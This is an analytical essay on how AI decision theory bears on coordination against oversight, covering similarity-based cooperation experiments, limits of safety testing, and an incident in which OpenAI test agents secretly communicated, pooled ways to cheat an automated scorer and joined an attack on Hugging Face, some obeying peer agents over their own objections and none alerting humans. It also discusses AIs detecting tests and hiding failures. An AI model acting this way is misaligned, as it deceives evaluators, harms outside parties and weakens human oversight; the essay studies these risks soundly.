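These results don't show how a model would choose when a great deal is at stake. The points were worth nothing outside the game, so multiplying them by 10 gave the model nothing more to gain or lose. The experiment can test whether models take the ratios between payoffs into account, but not whether the prospect of a catastrophe or a real advantage would lead a model to abandon its calculation.

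Some other results are hard to explain with any decision theory. When the score measured difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. The change in wording shouldn't matter, because a partner who is 90% similar is also 10% different. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

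Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. A match between coin tosses is no evidence about how a partner will choose and doesn't mean that the two players share a decision procedure, so neither EDT nor FDT gives it any weight. Gemini and Claude Haiku still responded to the score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about a quarter of the time and Gemma about two-thirds of the time.

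Models also overestimate how similar they are. On a very hard exam, different models' answers agreed so little that models given the measured agreement defected almost every time. They averaged 1.02 points, and mutual defection gives each player 1. When each model instead judged the similarity by reading another's answers and explanations, the similarity scores were much higher, and with those scores the average rose to 1.62 points.

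The mistake made both players better off here, because each player only needs to believe that the other will choose the same way in order to cooperate. Showing that AI systems are quite different therefore doesn't rule out cooperation among them, since it may be enough for each to read the others' reasoning and find it familiar. Someone could also exploit this to manipulate a model by giving it a false similarity score.

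### Adding a third player

A joint move against oversight would involve many systems, so the three-player version of the experiment is the most relevant. Each player has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A lone contributor ends up with 0.5.

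The models cooperated much less than they did with a single partner. Claude Haiku stopped contributing. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed at all only when the similarity was 100%. Only Gemini still contributed at high rates when the similarity was 60% or more.

Kundu and colleagues point out that when a contributor's similarity to each of its two partners is 50%, the chance that both will contribute is only 25%. That may well be why the models hesitated, but it isn't a good reason to hesitate. A contributor gets back half a point from its own contribution and half a point from each partner's. If each partner matches the choice to contribute with probability s and otherwise keeps its point, contributing is worth 0.5 + 2 × 0.5s = 0.5 + s. Keeping the point is worth 1, so contributing is better whenever s is above 50%. EDT therefore gives the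 same advice as it does with one partner, although the models followed it less with two.

The same reading of similarity gives a threshold of only about 53% in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 systems must join. Large numbers are therefore hardly an obstacle to mirrored cooperation in theory, but adding one player disrupted it in most of the models tested. This is some reassurance about joint moves that rely on silent, parallel reasoning, although it comes from five inexpensive models that, like the rest, mostly ran at a low reasoning setting. More capable models may be better at this kind of cooperation if the trend in DTBench carries over from opinions to choices.

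The coordination problem between systems that share a goal resembles the stag hunt, another of the games. Each player can safely hunt a hare alone or join in hunting a stag, which yields more but succeeds only if the other player joins too. Even without any information about similarity, the models mostly hunted the stag. The similarity score mattered mainly when it was low, because a low score gave them a reason to doubt that the other player would join.

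### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack grew out of difficult security tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests and intended each to work alone. In six days of work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research established that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

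The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests, but OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for a way to cheat that would work for all of them, so a method of cheating was a public good, like the common pot in the three-player game.

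The agents contributed freely, unlike the models in that game. METR found that they shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks and didn't seem to leave the work to others. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results might help the other agents. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One such agent still had a large budget but went ahead because it concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still had a good chance of passing, considered a risky experiment but dropped the plan after estimating that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

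Followers of CDT could have done most of what the agents did in this incident, because the agents could communicate. They made requests, assigned tasks, answered one another and saw who was already taking part. Over 90% of the 533 agents active when the attack began soon joined it, and one justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing it. An agent that sees others acting and expects help in return has ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. The incident therefore doesn't show that the copies cooperated because they knew they would all decide alike.

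The sacrifices at the end of a run are harder to explain by self-interest, because an agent that has shut itself down can't benefit from anyone's gratitude. A selfish follower of CDT would treat this as the known last round of a repeated game, where cooperating can't bring later rewards. But an agent that cares about its peers can make such a sacrifice under any of the three theories, and so can one that has learned to do what other agents ask.

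### Why the agents helped one another

METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test would be scored, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were responding partly to another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were partly helping peers or returning favours. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but the labels suggest that most agents expected some benefit to their own task, even if many had only a vague idea of what it would be.

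Some agents wrote that sharing would be "altruistic" or would help the "collective". Others deferred to a coordinator. OpenAI describes an agent that objected to taking unauthorised action against a real company but proceeded when another agent told it to. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

METR did not investigate how training led the agents to behave like this, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a partial answer. The company trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own ways of collaborating, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where collaboration is rewarded. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall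 rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

That explains why agents looked for one another, but not why some gave up their own chances. OpenAI may have rewarded agents for the results of their whole group. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their task, so the group can expect one success. If one agent gives up its own attempt and this raises the others' chances to 30% each, the group can expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 successes. The sacrifice increases the agent's expected reward if training rewards the group's total, but reduces it if training rewards only the agent's own success. After enough training on group totals, an agent might make the same sacrifice in a test where nobody adds up the scores.

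OpenAI used team rewards in earlier research on game-playing agents, but hasn't said whether it used them for these models. Agents in Anthropic's tests cooperated far less smoothly, and some sabotaged one another, so capability alone doesn't seem to produce this kind of teamwork.

A rival hypothesis, which doesn't require a group reward, is that an agent would give up its own task because another agent told it to. An agent that handles one part of a larger job may do best by following the instructions it finds around it, without working out how its part helps the whole. A group-minded agent should weigh the benefit to the others, while an obedient one should respond to pressure. The records contain examples of both. Some agents volunteered for risky experiments before anyone asked, and others hesitated until a recruiter insisted.

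On either account, the agents' decision theory had little to do with the attack. If training taught them to value the group's success, it changed their goals, and with those goals CDT, EDT and FDT can all recommend a sacrifice that helps the group enough. If it taught them to follow one another's instructions, they were hardly comparing outcomes. If a developer had trained these agents to follow CDT and changed nothing else, much the same attack might have happened.

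The incident also fell short of a full joint move against oversight. The agents tried to fool an automated scoring program, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people. They did not try to remove people's ability to stop them, and people did stop them.

METR's findings give more cause for concern about plans to have AI systems monitor one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI had not assigned them to monitor their peers or offered them anything for reporting, so the transcripts don't show what they would have done with a clear channel and a reward.

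## Whether behaviour in common cases predicts behaviour in rare ones

The reassurance combines two claims. The first is that common cases make up most of what matters, which is false if the stakes in a rare disagreement are high enough. The second is that good conduct in common cases is evidence of good conduct in rare ones. If good conduct does carry over, designers don't need to know how serious the rare cases are, because the system will probably behave well in them too.

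People often predict how someone will behave in rare cases from how they behave in common ones. A bank manager might give a teller the keys to the vault after ten years in which the till has never been short. That is sensible if the teller is honest, but a prudent thief would have the same record, since a few stolen notes aren't worth losing a job over.

### Identical records

Suppose a designer has a long record of a system's choices and wants to know whether the system follows CDT or EDT. By Bayes' rule,

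odds of CDT against EDT after the record = odds before × P(record | CDT) / P(record | EDT)

If two decision theories recommend the same act in every recorded case, and an agent would follow either one equally reliably, the record is equally probable under both. It therefore doesn't change the odds on which theory the agent follows. A designer who began at even odds is still at even odds after a million such cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind can't solve it.

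A single case where the theories disagree is more informative than all those where they agree. Suppose a follower of CDT would defect against its copy 95% of the time, and a follower of EDT 10% of the time. One defection then multiplies the odds that the agent follows CDT rather than EDT by 9.5, and three independent defections multiply them by about 857. Some common cases are therefore useful evidence. For example, copies may often haggle over small stakes, and the theories can disagree about what they should do.

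Even a record of many low-stakes disagreements between the theories fits more than one rule, though. A system might follow EDT when fewer than 1,000 units are at stake and CDT when more are. If every test involved fewer than 1,000 units, its choices would match those of a system that always follows EDT.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from machine learning. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody can distinguish this agent from one that wants coins until someone moves the coin. A tester could distinguish CDT from EDT by changing only what a system believes about its partner, much as Kundu and colleagues did with their similarity scores.

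Motives can be as hard to tell apart as decision theories. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares an AI that wants a high reward on its current task with one that wants to be the system its developers deploy. Both try to score well in training, but they could behave differently when monitoring a copy of themselves. The AI that wants reward would report the copy's misconduct if reporting earned a reward, but the AI that wants to be deployed might keep quiet in case its developers withdrew both of them.

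The article suggests distinguishing an AI that wants reward from one that wants to be deployed with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI control of its own training inside a sealed-off computer. The first should give itself the maximum reward, while the second should decline, since accepting would expose it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and developers who trained against bad results might teach it not to believe such offers.

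### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, this chance is 5% when

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

A system that fails more often than 3 times in 10,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a system that made a million decisions a day would fail about 300 times a day.

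The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 scenarios with 100 minor variations each, and the system always treats variations of a scenario alike, there are effectively only 100 tests. The upper bound is then about 3%, a hundred times higher.

The bound also covers only the kinds of case that the testers sampled. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is grave, and a system fails every grave decision but no others. A random sample of 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no grave ones, so the system will probably pass. The bound is still correct, because the overall failure rate is only 1 in 100,000, but it gives no information about the grave decisions.

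Testing the grave case directly would take few trials, but even one genuine test is hard to arrange. In the earlier example, a grave divergence lost 10 million units and the thousand small ones lost 1,000 together. If the grave situation has a 1 in 100 chance of arising, its expected loss exceeds that of the small ones only if the system has more than a 1% chance of choosing badly in it. Ruling that out at the 95% level takes 299 tests with no bad choices.

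The same failure rate can also produce very different risks when disaster requires many systems to fail together. Suppose disaster follows only if 60 of 100 systems fail at the same moment, and each fails 3 times in 10,000. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is practically zero. If they are copies that all fail on the same input, it is 3 in 10,000. Testing one system at a time doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

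Testers can improve on random sampling by searching for failures. Redwood Research tried this in a project that its lead researcher discussed in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). It wanted a filter that would catch every story continuation in which someone gets hurt, and it used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a system and then training the system on them. Redwood later added a note to its report (also available as BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*) admitting that its tone had been too positive given "our somewhat weak results". Searching is still better than random sampling when failures are rare, but it can only find failures that the searchers can produce in a test.

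### Rehearsals

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) defines a dangerous input as a situation in which an AI could successfully go rogue. People can train and test an AI on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on dangerous ones. Checking this directly would mean running the risk they want to avoid, and they wouldn't get a second try after a complete loss of control.

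Testers can only stage a safe version of the grave case, and a capable system might notice that it is safe. Even without recognising every test, a system could behave well by default and misbehave only when it sees something that testers can't fake. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which someone has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Testers also have fewer safe inputs to use on more capable systems. Even a long conversation with an AI is dangerous if it is good enough at manipulation.

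Another drawback of rehearsing a mirrored choice is that each rehearsal teaches a follower of EDT about its own habits, which weakens its reason to cooperate with a copy. If the agent starts out thinking every cooperation rate equally likely, a third of its uncertainty about its next act comes from not knowing its rate. After 97 rehearsals that it remembers, that share falls to a hundredth, whatever it did in them. If the agent gives up a tenth as much by cooperating as it gains from its copy's cooperation, EDT recommends cooperating at the start and defecting after the rehearsals. Testers might conclude that the system had stopped cooperating with its copies, even though it would still cooperate in a kind of choice it had never met.

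It may still be possible to infer how an AI will behave in dangerous cases from how it behaves in safe ones. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. An AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. Carlsmith adds that testers can run far more experiments on an AI than on a person, and he expects AIs to be tested more thoroughly than even people in positions of great trust.

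The comparison with Bob is weaker if the AI is trying to mislead its testers. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, along with judging complicated behaviour and understanding how an AI works inside. He thinks the remaining scientific problem is much easier if developers can rule out deception.

A system might also behave safely because it refuses certain acts whatever their results. Its decision theory would then not affect whether it joined a move against oversight, since CDT, EDT and FDT all choose by comparing results. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* acknowledges a standard worry that such a system, if it also has long-term goals, may look for the nearest harmful plan that avoids the acts it refuses.

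Tests can also go out of date. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns against assuming that an AI's motives will stay the same after deployment. One instance might adopt an ambitious goal while working on a hard task and pass that goal to other instances through shared memory. The system that faces a high-stakes choice could then differ in important ways from the one that passed the tests.

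### What reinforcement learning favours

Training can affect choices that never came up in training, because a system may learn a general way of reasoning and use it everywhere. Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect this. Training reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in many situations, and extra reasoning that never affects behaviour during training may disappear. A special exception for grave choices would be such extra reasoning. These are good reasons to think that behaviour in common cases carries over to rare ones, but they don't show which general rule the system learns.

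In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this question for value-based learners. Such a learner estimates how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. In their environments, rewards depend on both the action and the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action.

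In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5, the large one is 10, and the predictor knows the policy. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. The average rewards are then:

- when the learner takes one box: 10x
- when it takes both: 10x + 5
- for the policy as a whole: 5 + 5x

Whatever the learner's probability x of one-boxing, two-boxing earns it 5 more than one-boxing in its experience, so it learns to two-box more and more often. As x falls from 1 to 0, its average reward falls from 10 to 5, the lowest of any policy.

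Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the policy is in place. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem, and always defecting is the only one in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same policy. The learner has no explicit decision theory, but it ends up choosing as CDT recommends.

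The proof has important limits. Some learners never settle on a policy, and a learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box because it never discovers that two boxes pay more. If the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way that surprises her, one-boxing can bring the higher reward in the learner's own experience. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies end up choosing as EDT recommends. They leave policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, for later research.

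The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that seek a high score from an overseer who calculates the expected value of their actions. Such an agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, if the overseer follows EDT and gives one-boxing a higher score, even a CDT agent has a reason to take one box, because doing so causes the higher score.

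Training that favours CDT may not prevent collusion either. Redwood Research considers an AI in which each action seeks only its own reward. Suppose earlier actions help later ones seize control of the reward system. Under CDT, the later actions have no reason to repay help they have already received, so the earlier ones have no reason to give it. But once the later actions control the reward system, they would give up almost nothing by repaying the help, so even a slight regard for the other actions could be enough to make the collusion work.

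### Training Kimi against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested whether practice in small dilemmas would change a language model's broader views on decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 one-shot dilemmas in which the other player was always another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. In some dilemmas the instances were rival stallholders or captains fishing the same lake. Others had hardly any story, and each instance named a number and scored points depending on whether the numbers were prime. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "decision theory", but Kimi recognised the dilemma anyway.

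At each step of training, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded an answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then made answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose 15 answers cooperate and one defects, with the payoffs given earlier:

- the defector earns 2 points against every other answer, an average of 2
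- each cooperator earns 1 point against 14 others and loses 1 against the defector, an average of about 0.87
- the average for the whole group is about 0.94

Training therefore reinforces defection and discourages cooperation whenever the 16 answers include both. If all the answers are the same, they all get the same grade and there is nothing to reinforce. Because the rule compares each answer with the others in its group, it reinforces defection even though a group that always cooperates earns 1 point per answer and a group that always defects earns 0.

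After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so most of the change was on questions unlike the training. Of the other 21, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract.

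The new attitude did not appear in every question. After training, Kimi agreed 18 times out of 20 that it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, up from zero before. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. The mention of LessWrong seems to have led Kimi to argue itself back into cooperating. In another question, the researchers told Kimi that most LessWrong users take one box and asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. After training, 25% of its answers favoured CDT, up from 12%.

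These results partly support the reassurance. Habits from small, common cases can spread to unfamiliar ones, so tests on small cases can reveal something about a system's general outlook. But the results also show that an outlook can spread without anyone choosing it. A developer who trained a model to bargain well might accidentally change its views on predictors and stag hunts. However, the results cover only Kimi's stated opinions, and it might not act on them.

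The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They used simplified dilemmas and a method designed to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models this way. Ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT more weakly and erratically, but models could undergo far more of that training. Developers might also find the effect easy to override.

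One possible remedy is to have the model work out which policy it would want every instance to follow, and then follow that policy. With the usual payoffs it would always cooperate, so there would be no defections to reinforce. But the remedy can fail if the temptation is larger. If a lone defector earns 4 points instead of 2, and every instance cooperates with probability c, the average score is

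c² − c(1 − c) + 4c(1 − c) = 3c − 2c²

This is highest when c is 3/4, so under the best shared policy a quarter of the answers would defect, and training would reinforce them. A model that couldn't randomise reliably might then drift towards always defecting. The researchers suggest giving it an outside source of random numbers. Alternatively, developers could tell the model to follow CDT during this training, hoping it would treat defection as obeying an instruction and not start defecting elsewhere.

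### Low stakes and catastrophes

Small divergences are easier to manage because developers can correct a system after it makes mistakes. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such situations, the system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while on a new kind of case, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much, so developers don't need to foresee every difficult case.

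Christiano also puts this in mathematical terms. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value, assuming good decisions afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can train it on the latest results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of

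ρ × k × √T

Suppose the constant is 1, ρ is 1 unit and k is 100. Over a million decisions, the limit on total loss is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The limit per decision shrinks because √T grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions. Such a limit can be proved for some simple kinds of learning, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks.

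The limit depends on the worst decision, however rare it is. If a single decision could lose 10 million units, as in the ledger, the limit for a million decisions would rise from 100,000 units to a trillion, which is too high to give any protection. Christiano's low-stakes setting also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people. A successful joint move against oversight would break that condition. Christiano therefore divides the alignment problem roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes". Small disagreements over haggling fall under low stakes, and a joint move falls under catastrophes.

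Low stakes in each decision don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in thousands of small steps. People could still lose control if they didn't understand the steps. Retraining helps only if people can recognise bad results, and a system that learns to hide small failures can keep producing them.

It seems premature to call the low-stakes problem essentially solved, as one reader of Christiano's essay has since done. Redwood Research reports that current AIs routinely cheat to score well on tasks, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests, and that they play down problems in their work. This behaviour persists even though developers have plenty of chances to correct it.

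To predict how a system would behave in a catastrophe, Carlsmith suggests studying safe changes of situation that resemble the shift from ordinary cases to catastrophic ones. Developers could train a system on small dilemmas with its copies, then test it on a larger and quite different kind it has never seen. The Kimi experiment is a modest example, since it trained the model on one kind of problem and tested it on others. If a disposition survived many such changes, that would be better evidence about catastrophes than any number of further tests on haggling, provided the system wasn't behaving well just because it could detect that the stakes were safe.
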